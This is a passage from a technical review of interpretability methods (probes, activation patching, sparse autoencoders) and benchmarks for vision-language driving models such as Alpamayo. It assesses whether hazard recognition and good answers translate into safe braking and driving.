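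Activation maps and attention maps are both easy to overinterpret. *VLG-Drive* (2026) reports that the strip of road the car will drive along covers 2.19% of its driving model's visual grid but receives 12.89% of the attention. This pattern is sensible, but the map would look the same if later layers ignored the information gathered by attention. In *Driving the Wrong Way*, Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) report that some internal features concern lighting or the car's own motion, which a map can't highlight because they have no specific location in the image. In one model they studied, the network's structure produced a strong signal at the centre of the map regardless of what the image showed there.

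An engineer has to change the attention to find out whether it affects the path. Prasad, Ullrich and Graichen (2026), in *Inference-Time Attention Steering for Vision-Language-Action Driving Models*, did this with Alpamayo 1 in 50 synthetic lane-change scenes. They raised the attention scores of the tokens covering the vehicle ahead by up to 4. If those tokens had 2% of the attention, adding 4 would raise their share to about 53%, because it multiplies their weight by exp(4), or about 55, before normalization.

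Changing attention to the vehicle in the last eight layers moved the path by about 17 centimetres on average, and changing it in all 36 layers moved the path by 67.6 centimetres. Changing the random seed alone moved it by 3.23 metres, so the researchers had to keep the seed fixed to detect the effect. Attention to the vehicle therefore has a real but small influence on the path. More attention to a hazard doesn't necessarily make the model more cautious, because the path tended to shift towards the vehicle, which is the wrong direction if the object is a pedestrian.

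### Linear probes

A linear probe takes the activations from one layer and estimates whether something is present in the scene. It is a weighted sum:

probe score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b

The a values are activations. The weights w and the constant b come from training on labelled examples, while the driving model stays unchanged.

In *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) generated simulated street images that were identical except for one detail, such as whether a pedestrian was there. They trained probes on images from eight simulated towns and tested them on another. In five small VLMs, including the driving model DriveFusionQA, probes could detect a pedestrian's presence almost perfectly from the middle layers of the image encoder onwards. The probes mostly couldn't detect which way the pedestrian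 was walking, and performance fell quickly with distance.

Comparing probe results with the model's answers separates two kinds of mistake. A wrong answer is a perceptual failure if a probe can't find the relevant information in the activations, and a cognitive failure if it can. More training on small or distant pedestrians might fix perceptual failures but would probably do little for cognitive ones.

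A probe can fail even when the activations contain the information it tests for. Theodoridis and colleagues, for example, averaged the activations over all the image patches, which could hide a pedestrian who fills only one of 160 tokens. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that it affects the path.

### A hazard that the model represents but doesn't avoid

In *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) found this problem in Alpamayo 1.5. Using the CARLA simulator, they placed stationary obstacles in the car's lane, 8 to 30 metres ahead, and made matching scenes without them. A linear probe separated the two kinds of scene with an AUROC of 0.998 (the maximum is 1), yet 58.1% of the planned paths ran into the obstacle's footprint.

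Some of those paths had no room to stop. Every scene with an obstacle 8 to 12 metres away produced an intrusion, but at 8 metres a large obstacle was sometimes unavoidable. At 12 metres and beyond, the researchers showed that the car could have stopped, using a method that changes the path as the model generates it:

new path = old path + model's correction − push towards stopping in time

They calculated the push from the obstacle's exact position, without changing the model's weights. Intrusions fell to 14.5%, and all the remaining ones were at 8 metres. The part of the model that generates paths could therefore produce the braking. The model also contained the information about the obstacle, but that information had too little influence on the path.

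On 120 real recordings, removing the car's recent motion history changed the planned forward movement roughly ten times as much as blanking the cameras did. This fits what Song and colleagues found when they mirrored the motion history given to a different model.

In 273 scenes from real recordings with a stationary object ahead, the planned distance followed the car's speed and was unrelated to the distance to the object. This result is less convincing because most of the objects were vehicles parked at the kerb that required no braking, so a good driver's path might show the same pattern.

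The simulated results are strong evidence that a good probe score doesn't guarantee safe braking. They don't show how often Alpamayo 1.5 would hit something on real roads, and none of the tests used a partly hidden pedestrian. Cercola and colleagues acknowledge that their probe shows only that the information is recoverable, not that the model uses it.

### Copying activations between two scenes

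Activation patching tests directly whether particular activations affect an output. As *PatchLens* (2026) explains, it takes three runs of the model. On the example street, an engineer would run the model once with the pedestrian and once without, then run the empty scene again while copying in some activations from the pedestrian run. The effect is a simple difference:

effect = braking with the copied activations − braking in the unaltered empty scene

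If copying the activations at the edge of the van makes the car brake, those activations carry information that affects the path. If nothing changes, the relevant information may be in another layer or token.

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) points out that each combination of layer and position needs its own run. For Alpamayo 1, with 2,560 image tokens and 36 layers, checking them all would take 92,160 runs for one pair of scenes. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) cites research showing that results can vary substantially with the measure and how the experimenter constructs the pair, so an engineer should choose both before looking at the results.

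### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only what its designer thought to label. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for patterns without labels. It takes a list of activations x and rewrites it as a combination of learned directions called features, using as few of them as possible. In Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, training an SAE means minimising a reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty:

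loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |z_m|)

Here x̂ is the reconstruction, z₁ to z_m are the strengths of the features, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Suppose x is (3, 4), λ is 0.1, and there are three features: "van" with direction (1, 0), "pedestrian" with direction (0, 1), and "pedestrian beside van" with direction (0.6, 0.8).

| Features used | Reconstruction | Squared error | Sparsity penalty | Loss |
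|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van 3, pedestrian 4 | (3, 4) | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Pedestrian 4 | (0, 4) | 9 | 0.4 | 9.4 |
| Pedestrian beside van 5 | (3, 4) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If vans and pedestrians often appear together in the training images, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) may learn one feature for the pair, because the combined feature gives the lowest loss. An engineer who labelled that feature "pedestrian" would be misled. The engineer can test the label by editing the image and checking whether the feature responds, and can test the feature's effect by raising or removing it and measuring the change in the path.

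### Features in a small planner

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) ran both tests on a small planner that generates 50 candidate paths and picks the one with the lowest predicted error. The planner has no language model. Its inputs are one front-camera image, four seconds of past motion and a route instruction (straight, left or right). Instead of using a sparsity penalty, the SAE keeps only the 24 strongest of its 384 features for each scene.

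The researchers grouped features that tended to be active together. The most active group in a scene matched the route instruction 98.3% of the time. This confirms that the SAE preserved the instruction, but the planner had received it as an input, so the result gives little evidence about whether the features represent the road. The accuracies for the three instructions (99.8% for straight, 92.9% for left and 86.4% for right) imply that the instruction was "straight" in 78% to 89% of the scenes, so always answering "straight" would also have scored well.

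To measure the image's influence, the researchers ran each image with different instructions and motion histories. The image alone accounted for 14.3% of the variation in the features, and its interactions with the other inputs accounted for another 18.5%. The remaining two-thirds came from the instruction and the motion. These shares depend on the inputs compared, and the test used only two motion histories, a stopped car and a car moving at about 6 metres per second.

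In the test closest to the example street, the researchers edited 145 images by turning green lights red and adding stop signs and pedestrians. For each of the most responsive features, they compared how much the edit changed the feature with how much planned braking changed when they raised the feature directly. If a feature linked pedestrians to braking, adding a pedestrian would increase the feature, and raising the feature would increase braking. The two changes were in the same direction 61% of the time, compared with about 50% by chance, and their correlation was 0.172. Gagvani and colleagues call the match moderate, but that correlation accounts for only about 3% of the variation. The feature that most reliably caused braking belonged to the group for fast, straight driving, so an engineer relying on the group's label would not have expected that effect.

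They also trained a small network that uses the SAE features to correct the planner's choice of path. It cut the average displacement error over five seconds by 3.44%, compared with 2.74% using the original activations and 2.86% using an encoder of the same size without SAE training. The planner's error was 1.40 metres, so the gain was about 5 centimetres, of which the SAE contributed about 1 centimetre. All these tests were open-loop, so they don't show whether changing a feature would prevent a collision.

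### Faults in two larger planners

Motzkus and Bernhard applied sparse autoencoders to GTRS and iPad, two planners that score candidate paths but are not VLMs, using recordings from the NAVSIM benchmark. GTRS scores each path separately for things like collisions, traffic lights and staying on the road, so researchers can trace a feature's effect on each score. Motzkus and Bernhard named features by looking at the scenes that activated them most strongly. They then replaced influential features with their average values and measured how the scores changed.

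One fault in GTRS was that a feature for a car ahead affected the traffic-light score. Cars often stop ahead at red lights, so GTRS had apparently learned to treat the car as a sign of a red light. That clue would be missing at an empty junction. In iPad, removing the rear camera left the features unchanged, which suggests that the planner did not use that camera.

A third finding was that one GTRS feature harmed several scores, and two other features were closely related to it. To correct this, the researchers set all three to zero without retraining the model.

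| Measure | SAE unchanged | Three features removed |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| Staying on the road | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| Avoiding at-fault collisions | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Obeying traffic lights | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |

The original planner without an SAE scored 0.524, so the correction improved the score on this benchmark. But it had no effect on the traffic-light fault, and part of the gain came from more cautious driving, which reduced progress. Inserting a larger SAE without removing any features had already raised the score to 0.552, so a better score doesn't prove that the researchers understood the features they removed. Removing three randomly chosen features would be a useful control.

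### Concept layers

A concept layer converts activations into one value for each concept on a predefined list, such as "pedestrian" or "red light". In the strictest design, the rest of the network receives only those values, so an engineer can set "pedestrian" to zero and check whether the car still brakes. The weakness, as with object detectors, is that the planner receives no separate value for a hazard missing from the list.

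Kravets and colleagues use a looser version in general-purpose VLMs. They train the connection between the image encoder and the language model so that image tokens match features already labelled for text. Changing "dog" to "cat" in the tokens that cover a dog can then change the model's description without altering the rest of the scene.

The image encoder strongly affects whether such labels appear in the right place. In one model, the token that most strongly activated an object's label lay inside the object's box 92.7% of the time with the encoder DINOv2, but only 20.1% with CLIP. With CLIP, a "pedestrian" label could be most active on the wrong side of the street, so it would be poor evidence that the model had located the person behind the van.

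These methods have made less progress on driving VLMs than on planners. Researchers have probed the Alpamayo models and altered their attention, but both SAE studies of driving examine planners without a language model. Motzkus and Bernhard write that detailed analysis of concepts in driving VLMs and VLAs is still largely missing.

### Evidence about the pedestrian behind the van

An engineer could combine these methods on the example street as follows:

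1. Record the van with and without a dummy pedestrian behind it, in the same glare, and repeat this on many streets.
2. Train a probe on the tokens that cover the edge of the van, then test it on streets and vans left out of training.
3. Copy those tokens' activations from the pedestrian scene into the empty one, with the same random seed and a motion history in which the car hasn't begun to brake. The planned path should become shorter.
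4. Copy them in the other direction, from the empty scene into the pedestrian scene. The braking should weaken.
5. Repeat both copies with tokens from an irrelevant part of the image, such as a tree. The path should hardly change.

The pattern of results would help to locate the fault.

| Result | Likely problem | Where to look for a repair |
|---|---|---|
| The probe can't detect the pedestrian | The cameras or image encoder lose the person, or the probe is too simple | Image resolution, the telephoto camera, training on partly hidden people |
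| The probe works, but copying doesn't affect the path | The path depends too little on that information | Training that requires braking when the motion history gives no clue |
| The car can't brake enough even when given the pedestrian's exact position | The path generator can't produce the response, or it is too late to stop | The path generator, or earlier detection |

Even a clear effect on braking isn't enough if the braking comes too late. In the CARLA tests, most of Alpamayo 1.5's paths at 8 metres slowed nearly to a stop but still entered the obstacle's footprint. On the example street, the path has to end less than 20 metres ahead.

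### Debugging, monitoring and crash investigation

Debugging is the least demanding use of these methods. An engineer can spend hours on one scene and tolerate false leads, as long as they test each lead with an intervention before anybody changes the model. The "car ahead" feature is a useful lead because it suggests a specific new test with traffic lights and no other cars. After any repair, the engineer has to rerun the whole driving test, since removing a feature can affect situations they never examined.

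A runtime monitor has to work on scenes that nobody has inspected, with a threshold set in advance. *Observe Before You Alert* (2026) describes a driver-alert system in which a small network estimates danger from a VLM's internal activations over eight frames. In robotics, *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) uses a single attention unit that tracks the target object to supply a collision filter. Only a few units in that model carry a strong signal, so developers would have to recheck their choice of unit after every update.

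Cercola and colleagues show how such a monitor can fail. They trained readouts of Alpamayo 1.5's activations to decide when to brake and where to stop. At new sites in CARLA, braking with these readouts cut intrusions from 65.0% to 11.7%. The hazard readout stopped working in a second simulator whose images looked different. Retraining it there helped, but it still distinguished vehicles from empty road better than stopped vehicles from moving ones, so a car using it might brake for ordinary traffic.

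To reproduce the model's activations after a crash, an investigator needs records of the exact images, motion history, prompt, software version and random seed. The seed matters because, as Prasad and colleagues' result shows, a rerun with a different one could produce a path several metres from the one the car planned. With these records, the investigator could run the object-removal test on the crash scene and learn whether the pedestrian's presence had affected the path. Probes also need to be tested on other scenes before the crash, because an investigator who trains one afterwards could keep adjusting it until it gives the expected answer.

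## Whether good answers go with good driving

Hazard benchmarks rest on the assumption that a model that answers well also drives well. This assumption can fail, as it did with Alpamayo 1.5, whose activations encoded information about an obstacle that its path ran into. AUTOPILOT-VQA can't test the assumption because submissions contain only answers. Several other studies have compared how well many models answer with how well they drive, and their results conflict.

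### Objects that matter now, soon or not at all

The most detailed comparison is *CausalDriveBench*, which appeared in September 2026. Its 7,285 questions are about 815 moments from nuScenes, a set of recordings of city driving in Boston and Singapore. For each moment, the researchers sorted the visible objects by their effect on the car:

- An active object is affecting the car. Had it been absent for the past two seconds, the car would be moving differently.
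- A dormant object isn't affecting the car, but one realistic change within half a second could make it do so.
- A distractor is visible but has no plausible way of affecting the car in that time.

The definition of an active object X compares two states of the car:

X is active if S(scene) ≠ S(scene without X)

Here S is the car's speed, acceleration and change of heading. On the example street, the pedestrian about to step out is dormant until the car responds by braking, and then becomes active. The van is active if the car has moved over to give it room. Otherwise it is a distractor, because the rules for dormant objects exclude parked vehicles. The benchmark therefore covers a partly visible pedestrian, but not the caution a careful driver shows near a van in case somebody is behind it.

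The questions range from what is affecting the car to what would have happened if something had been different. Nearly half (46.8%) are about distractors, a third about active objects, and a fifth about dormant ones. Five out of six are yes-or-no questions, and the rest have four options.

Claude Opus 4.6, a general model, drafted the labels from camera images, maps and the positions of other road users. People then reviewed all 3,189 candidate scenes and corrected 46% of them, most often because the model had treated an irrelevant object as a cause. Two annotators separately labelled 50 scenes, and their agreement was 0.81 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was lower, at 0.63, for dormant objects, which matter most for anticipating a hazard.

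In a final check, someone who couldn't see the labels answered 365 of the questions and disagreed with the label on three. That is surprisingly few given the disagreement over dormant objects. The number may be low because the questions mostly cover clearer cases.

### What the question scores measure

The table shows each model's accuracy on the questions and its average displacement error over three seconds on the recorded scenes. The last column shows the share of hypothetical events, such as a pedestrian stepping out, that left the model's planned path essentially unchanged.

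| Model | Questions correct | Path error | Path unchanged by the event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Reason-2 (general) | 70.6% | 1.79 m | – |
| ImpromptuVLA-7B | 69.3% | 1.27 m | 23% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B (general) | 66.0% | 3.68 m | 24% |
| OpenREAD | 63.8% | 3.97 m | 43% |
| InternVL-3.5-8B (general) | 62.9% | 7.71 m | 22% |
| ORION | 57.3% | 8.10 m | 99% |
| UniDrive-VLA | 54.9% | 0.68 m | 42% |
| RecogDrive | 54.3% | 1.19 m | 89% |
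| SafeAuto | 49.4% | 5.43 m | – |
| WiseAD | 39.4% | 2.91 m | 17% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 36.9% | 1.31 m | 34% |
| SimLingo | 34.0% | 4.65 m | 80% |
| OmniDrive | 24.1% | 5.39 m | 47% |

Four models scored below the 45.8% expected from random guessing. A model with no causal understanding should score near chance, so something else lowered these scores. The grading software marked answers it couldn't parse as wrong, which is how the researchers explain ORION's 0% on the four-option questions.

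A tendency to favour "yes" or "no" probably also affects the scores. When asked whether an irrelevant object was influencing the car, ORION was right 94.1% of the time and SimLingo 14.3%. On questions about two independent causes of the car's behaviour, ORION scored 12.1% and SimLingo 72.5%. One would expect this reversal if one model mostly says yes and the other mostly says no. The researchers suspect such a bias on the questions about two causes, but they don't report what a model would score by always giving the same answer.

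The researchers also found that, on average, the ten driving models did 6.8 points better on active objects than on distractors, while the three general models did 6.5 points worse. They conclude that driving training teaches models to treat visually prominent objects as causes, but the same tendency to answer yes could produce much the same pattern.

### The cost of driving training

Four of the driving models can be compared with a general model from the same family as their language model. OpenREAD scored 2.3 points below Qwen3-VL-8B, and UniDrive-VLA 11.2 points below. RecogDrive, which was built on the older InternVL3, scored 8.7 points below InternVL-3.5-8B. Alpamayo 1.5 scored 33.7 points below Cosmos-Reason-2.

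*CausalDriveBench* attributes this spread to the rewards used in reinforcement learning. OpenREAD earned a reward for correct answers regardless of its path, while Alpamayo earned one for reasons that matched its path. The researchers suggest that Alpamayo's reward tied its reasoning to typical driving, so it did badly on unusual questions. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by training a model with a different reward, and UniDrive-VLA isn't among the three models they list as trained with reinforcement learning. OpenREAD had also practised answering driving questions, which is a simpler explanation for its small loss.

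They also looked inside Alpamayo 1.5 for the cause. Effective rank measures how many independent directions a layer's activations use across different inputs:

effective rank = exp(−(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …))

Here p₁ is the share of the variation along the first direction, p₂ the share along the second, and so on. The effective rank is 1 if all the variation lies along one direction. Over the last ten layers, Alpamayo 1.5's effective rank averaged between 1.4 and 3.7 on the three easier levels of question, compared with 43 to 58 for Cosmos-Reason-2, while OpenREAD's showed no such collapse.

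This is good evidence that the two driving models process the questions differently. It doesn't show that Alpamayo has lost the ability to reason about causes, because a model that was about to start every reply with the same word might produce similar results.

### Thirteen models are too few to rule out a link

The study claims that question accuracy and path error are statistically uncorrelated. The correlation across the 13 models is −0.1, where −1 would mean that better answers always went with smaller errors. A model's rank on question accuracy differs from its rank on path error by 4.5 places on average, close to the roughly 4.3 expected from two random orderings.

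With so few models, though, a study can detect only a strong link. The smallest correlation that reaches the usual 5% level of significance for n models is:

r = t / √(n − 2 + t²)

Here t is a standard threshold that depends on n. For 13 models t is 2.20, so r has to reach about 0.55. For the ten driving models alone, r has to reach 0.63. If the true correlation were 0.5 in size, a study of 13 models would miss it about 60% of the time. A study would need about 29 models to detect it 80% of the time.

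The data are compatible with correlations from about −0.6 to +0.5, so a fairly strong link between good answers and small errors remains possible. Leaving out the two models with the largest path errors, ORION and InternVL-3.5-8B, also changes the estimate from −0.1 to about −0.4. There is no good reason to leave them out, but a result that depends this much on two models can't establish that answering and planning are independent.

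Path error is also a poor measure of driving here. The researchers note that models with a dedicated component for computing positions did far better than models that write coordinates as text, which explains much of the spread from 0.68 to 8.10 metres. SimLingo's error was 4.65 metres, yet Hu and colleagues list it as a leading model on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark in the CARLA simulator, with a driving score of 85.94. SimLingo may cope badly with real camera images, but nobody would have predicted from its path error or its 34% on the questions that it could drive well anywhere.

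The recordings also contain few safety-critical moments. Cercola and colleagues searched nuScenes for frames in which a car was still approaching a stationary obstacle in its path at speed, and found only a handful. A model could therefore have a small path error on these recordings without ever having had to brake for a hazard.

### Paths for events that didn't happen

The benchmark tests action more directly with 1,000 reference trajectories for hypothetical changes to a scene. In one example, the car is turning left across an empty crossing, and the prompt adds a hypothetical person stepping off the far kerb. The model must answer whether the car would need to brake or steer, and then predict the car's path.

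Most models responded poorly. ImpromptuVLA-7B answered 69.3% of the benchmark's questions correctly, but its path changed meaningfully in the right direction in only 15.0% of these tests. WiseAD's path did so in 48.7% of them, though the model answered only 39.4% of the questions correctly. ORION planned nearly the same path whatever the prompt described.

It isn't clear that a driving model should do well on this test, because the event exists only in the text while the cameras show an empty crossing. A car that braked for every pedestrian mentioned in a sentence would be easy to mislead with false statements, the weakness *AutoTrust* tested for. Editing the pedestrian into the images, as Foutter and colleagues did with rare hazards, is a fairer test of whether the car would respond.

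The reference paths also have limits. Claude Opus 4.6 chose their points one at a time, while software checked for collisions, lane position and feasible movement. The researchers then rejected 177 of 1,177 paths for collisions or for leaving the road. One check limited changes in speed to 1.5 metres per second every half second, or 3 metres per second squared. At that rate, the car on the example street would need almost 19 of its 20 metres to stop. The references therefore contain no hard emergency braking, and braking harder than the reference increases a model's error.

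### Conflicting results on Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning

The researchers explain the gap between answers and paths with a masking experiment. In one scene, where the car accelerates straight through a green light, they hid the camera images, the car's past motion, or both from four models. They then replaced each model's reasoning with five incompatible versions: be cautious because a pedestrian is approaching, brake because the light is red, accelerate, turn left, or turn right.

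If the reasoning affected the trajectory, the five paths should have spread apart. Alpamayo 1.5's paths stayed together in every condition, even with both the images and motion hidden. OpenREAD's began to spread when the images were hidden and spread further without the motion. The two general models, Qwen3-VL-8B and Cosmos-Reason-2, mostly produced meaningless paths when the images were hidden. *CausalDriveBench* concludes that Alpamayo's reasoning has no measurable influence on its trajectory.

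Manalu and colleagues found otherwise, since their rewritten reasons moved Alpamayo 1.5's path by 0.64 metres on average. Several differences in method could explain the conflict:

| | Masking experiment | Manalu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes | One, at an open junction | 349 events |
| Recordings | nuScenes | NVIDIA's own |
| Measure | Whether the plotted paths visibly spread | Distance in metres |
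| Control | None for rewording | Paraphrases |

A shift of 0.64 metres would be hard to see on a plot of a path tens of metres long, so both studies could be right about what they measured. The path may also have been unusually hard to change in this scene, since a green light, an open road and an accelerating car all point to the same one.

The result with both inputs hidden is harder to explain, because the reasoning was then the only thing that distinguished an emergency stop from a left turn, and Alpamayo 1.5 still didn't respond to it. In *VLADriveBench*, the same model shortened its planned distance on an empty simulated road when researchers inserted text about a pedestrian. The replacement reasoning in the hidden-input test may therefore never have reached the part of the model that produces the path. Checking whether the replacement text changed the key-value cache, which the Action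 Expert reads, would help test this.

A third result, from Cercola and colleagues, lies between the other two. On 120 American clips, swapping the reasoning changed Alpamayo 1.5's forward movement less than any other change they tried. In CARLA, they then turned a stopped vehicle 8 metres ahead so that it stood across the lane. The share of written reasons that called for a stop rose from 10.4% to 99.0%, but the planned distance increased slightly, by 0.41 metres. Turning the vehicle also changed the image, so this test doesn't isolate the effect of the text, but it does show that someone reading the reasons would have expected a very different path.

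### Recognising an object and choosing an action

Answers about what to do are closer to driving than answers about what is in the scene. *Drive-P2D* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark earlier called AutoDriDM, tests whether good answers about the scene lead to good answers about what to do. Its 6,650 questions about front-camera images form three levels, with two tasks at each. Two experienced drivers labelled every question, and a third person settled disagreements.

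| Level and task | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen (72B) | Qwen (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object: which one matters most | 67.5% | 62.9% | 68.1% | 65.6% |
| Object: its state | 73.7% | 74.4% | 68.2% | 59.3% |
| Scene: weather and light | 92.5% | 76.7% | 77.2% | 65.2% |
| Scene: special factors, such as roadworks | 46.4% | 25.6% | 37.6% | 33.6% |
| Decision: best action | 57.0% | 49.5% | 54.7% | 40.9% |
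| Decision: safety of a given action | 51.9% | 55.1% | 38.2% | 35.5% |

The small Qwen model identified the most important object nearly as often as the large one, but chose the best action much less often. On the example street, a model like this might point to the pedestrian and then recommend keeping the same speed. These are older models, so the gap between levels is more informative than the scores.

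Tang and colleagues also measured the correlations between success on different tasks, which were mostly between −0.2 and 0.2. They conclude that better perception doesn't reliably lead to better decisions. If the correlations compare right and wrong answers scene by scene, they make the link look weaker than it is. Suppose a model identifies the important object in 68% of scenes, and chooses the right action 62% of the time when it does and 42% when it doesn't. That 20-point difference would matter a great deal in a car, but the correlation would be only 0.19.

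A more revealing test used 60 pairs of images that look nearly alike. If success on one image were independent of success on the other, a model that is right 57% of the time would get both right in about 32% of pairs. Almost all the models did worse than this calculation predicts, although the shortfall was statistically significant for only some. One explanation is that a model gives both images the same answer because they look alike, even though a small difference between them calls for different actions.

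Average scores were higher on scenes that experts rated high-risk than on the full set, mainly because the leading models chose better actions. Yu and colleagues found the reverse with WaymoQA. As with the cautious-action questions in *ObsDriveBench*, a model may score well on these scenes just by being cautious.

### Fifteen models that answered questions and drove

A recommended action is still only an answer. *DriveHierarchy* (2026) goes further by testing 15 VLMs on 14,000 questions and then having the same models drive in 100 simulated scenarios. Some of the scenarios involve pedestrians, sudden braking or obstacles. Each model received a front-camera image, a view from above and directions, and had to output the vehicle's controls. The driving score multiplies three parts:

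Driving score = route completed × safety × efficiency

A car that reaches its destination after hitting someone therefore can't make up for the collision with progress.

Unlike CausalDriveBench, this study found a link between good answers and good driving. The rank correlation with driving was 0.664 for questions about a single moment, 0.596 for questions that combine several views or moments, and 0.418 for questions about what will happen next. With 15 models, a correlation needs to reach about 0.52 to be significant, so only the first two are. The third kind of question, which had the weakest correlation, is the closest to hazard questions.

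The link may not be specific to driving. Larger models tend to be better at most things, including following unfamiliar instructions, and that could raise both scores without one ability depending on the other. Hardly any of the models could drive, so the correlation is also weak evidence about models good enough to consider for a car. The best, Gemma-3-27B, averaged 12.6, apparently out of 100, and 12 of the 15 scored below 5.

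The fine-tuning experiment is more interesting because it changes one model instead of comparing different ones. Qwen3-VL-8B's driving score rose from 0.9 to 8.0 after it was trained on questions only. This is the best evidence so far that learning to answer questions can improve driving.

The reason for the improvement is unclear, because training on very different questions helped by similar amounts. The driving score reached 4.9 after training on distances and locating objects, 5.2 after training on counting across cameras and relative positions, and 4.6 after training on predicting what road users would do. If particular skills were responsible, the scores would probably differ more. The training may have taught the model something more general, such as giving short numerical outputs in the right format. Training it on the same number of questions unrelated to driving would test this.

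### What closed-loop tests add

Alpamayo 2 Super's published results score its answers and its driving separately, so they show little about whether the two are linked. NVIDIA reports a score of 79.2 on LingoQA, a set of questions about driving videos. That put it first among 37 models, 7.0 points ahead of Qwen3-VL-32B and 23.2 ahead of GPT-4o. On 1,434 difficult recordings, the closest of its six trajectories was on average 0.911 metres from the human driver's path over 6.4 seconds. It scored 0.433 on NVIDIA's own reasoning benchmark.

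The AI-generated summary at the top of NVIDIA's post gives a closed-loop driving score of 1.50 ± 0.13 over 913 reconstructed scenes in the simulator AlpaSim. It adds that these runs revealed collisions and close encounters that open-loop measures miss. A score like this can rank models in the same simulator, but a deployer would also need to know how many collisions occurred and in how many scenes the car had to brake for something. The questions and the simulated drives use different scenes, so the scores can't show whether the model crashed in the situations it had misunderstood.

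Cercola and colleagues counted collisions for the previous model, Alpamayo 1.5. In their real recordings, where nothing required braking, only 2.5% of its planned paths entered the footprint of a stationary object. An evaluator with only those recordings would have had little reason for concern.

The researchers then reconstructed real scenes in AlpaSim and placed a stationary car in the lane 40 metres ahead. The model could replan repeatedly as it approached, which might have let it correct a poor first plan. Frontal collisions occurred in about one in four of the 24 scenes without the added car and about four in five with it. At the critical moments, gentle braking of at most 1.4 metres per second squared would have been enough to stop.

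A second test used vehicles already in the recordings, because an inserted car might look unnatural. In each scene, the vehicle ahead either drove on as recorded or stopped. In 24 scenes, the tested car had to brake to avoid hitting the stopped vehicle. Alpamayo 1.5 slowed by about 2 metres per second compared with its normal run, but still hit the stopped vehicle in 13 of them. It hit none of the vehicles that drove on. All these hazards were simulated, so the rates don't predict crashes on real roads, but they show a failure that was almost invisible in the original recordings.

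Open-loop tests can also rank models wrongly. On matched recordings, VaVAM, a driving model without language, planned far fewer paths through obstacles than Alpamayo 1.5. In closed-loop driving, the two models collided at the same rate, and VaVAM left the road in most runs. Some of its apparent avoidance was sideways movement that no safe driver would make. *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?* (He, Lu and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that driving depends on the images to different degrees in open-loop and closed-loop tests.

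### Connecting hazard recognition to the planner

Correctly recognizing a hazard can fail to help because the rest of the system doesn't use that information. Cercola and colleagues also tested Senna, a model that chooses a driving decision in words. Senna often mentioned the stopped vehicle in its output, so it could have correctly answered a question about the hazard, but it chose to slow down or stop in 12% of cases whether or not the vehicle was there.

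*Senna-2* (2026) describes a successor trained to make the language model's decision and the planner's path agree. The paper reports fewer collisions in closed-loop tests on 256 clips. This is encouraging, but the third stage of training used high-risk clips, and that exposure alone could have reduced collisions.

*Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) gives the clearest evidence that recognising a hazard can improve driving. The researchers trained a vision-language model to estimate the risk of a collision and fed that estimate to an existing planner in CARLA. The planner's driving score rose by 14.12%, and its score for avoiding infractions, such as collisions, rose by 19.23%. Further training on the same data without the risk estimate brought no improvement, so the extra data alone can't explain the gain.

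Whether the risk estimate helped the planner depended on its quality. The successful version used a training method that made estimated risk rise sharply as a collision developed. A version without that method gave noisier estimates, and the planner drove worse with them than with no estimate. On the example street, an estimate that rises just as the pedestrian starts to step out could help the planner brake in time, while one that rises and falls at every parked van could make its driving worse.

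## How the vehicle can catch the model's errors

If the glare makes the model miss the pedestrian behind the van, the harm depends on the model's role and on what else in the vehicle can detect the mistake in time.

### One missed pedestrian in three jobs

When the model labels recordings and wrongly marks a clip "no hazard", a second model or a person can still correct the label days later. Systematic errors are more dangerous than isolated ones. If 1% of labels are wrong at random, a model trained on them still learns mostly from correct ones, but if the labeller misses nearly every pedestrian in glare, that model may learn that glare means an empty road. A deployer therefore needs the labeller's miss rate for each kind of weather and light. The labeller's explanation should point to the frame and the part of the image that matter, so that a reviewer can check it quickly. It has to be true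 of the clip, but it doesn't have to be faithful to the labeller's reasoning unless someone uses it to predict the labeller's behaviour.

If a model that advises a planner misses a pedestrian, it may output "lane clear". A designer can limit the damage by letting the model's advice add caution but never remove it, so that "slow down" lowers the speed and "lane clear" changes nothing. The planner then misses one warning but still has its other inputs. False alarms matter more under this rule because each one slows the car. The model's reason for a warning should give an object and a position, such as a pedestrian at the right edge of the lane 20 metres ahead, which the planner can compare with lidar.

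When the model is driving and a pedestrian is in the car's path, the model has to detect the person within about a second and then brake, in all the conditions in which the car may drive itself. An explanation read afterwards can't prevent a crash. An explanation could help beforehand only if it was faithful and software checked it automatically.

### Checking the path before the car follows it

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes VLMs as too slow for real-time control and too weak at judging space, so Waymo's own VLM only supplies "hints" to the driving system. For example, if a vehicle is burning beside a lane that is physically clear, the VLM can prompt the car to turn around. A separate validation layer then checks every planned trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws, and acts as a backstop if a path risks a collision.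 This is Waymo's own account, and the post doesn't give the rate at which the layer misses dangerous paths or rejects safe ones. Waymo's crash record reflects the whole system rather than this layer alone.

NVIDIA presents its Alpamayo release as a model, a dataset and a simulator. A runtime monitor isn't among them, so a company that builds on Alpamayo has to develop one or get one elsewhere. The simulator can add artificial delays, so the company could use it to test whether its monitor reacts in time.

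The simplest check on a path is a rule about stopping distance:

stopping distance = speed × delay + speed² / (2 × braking)

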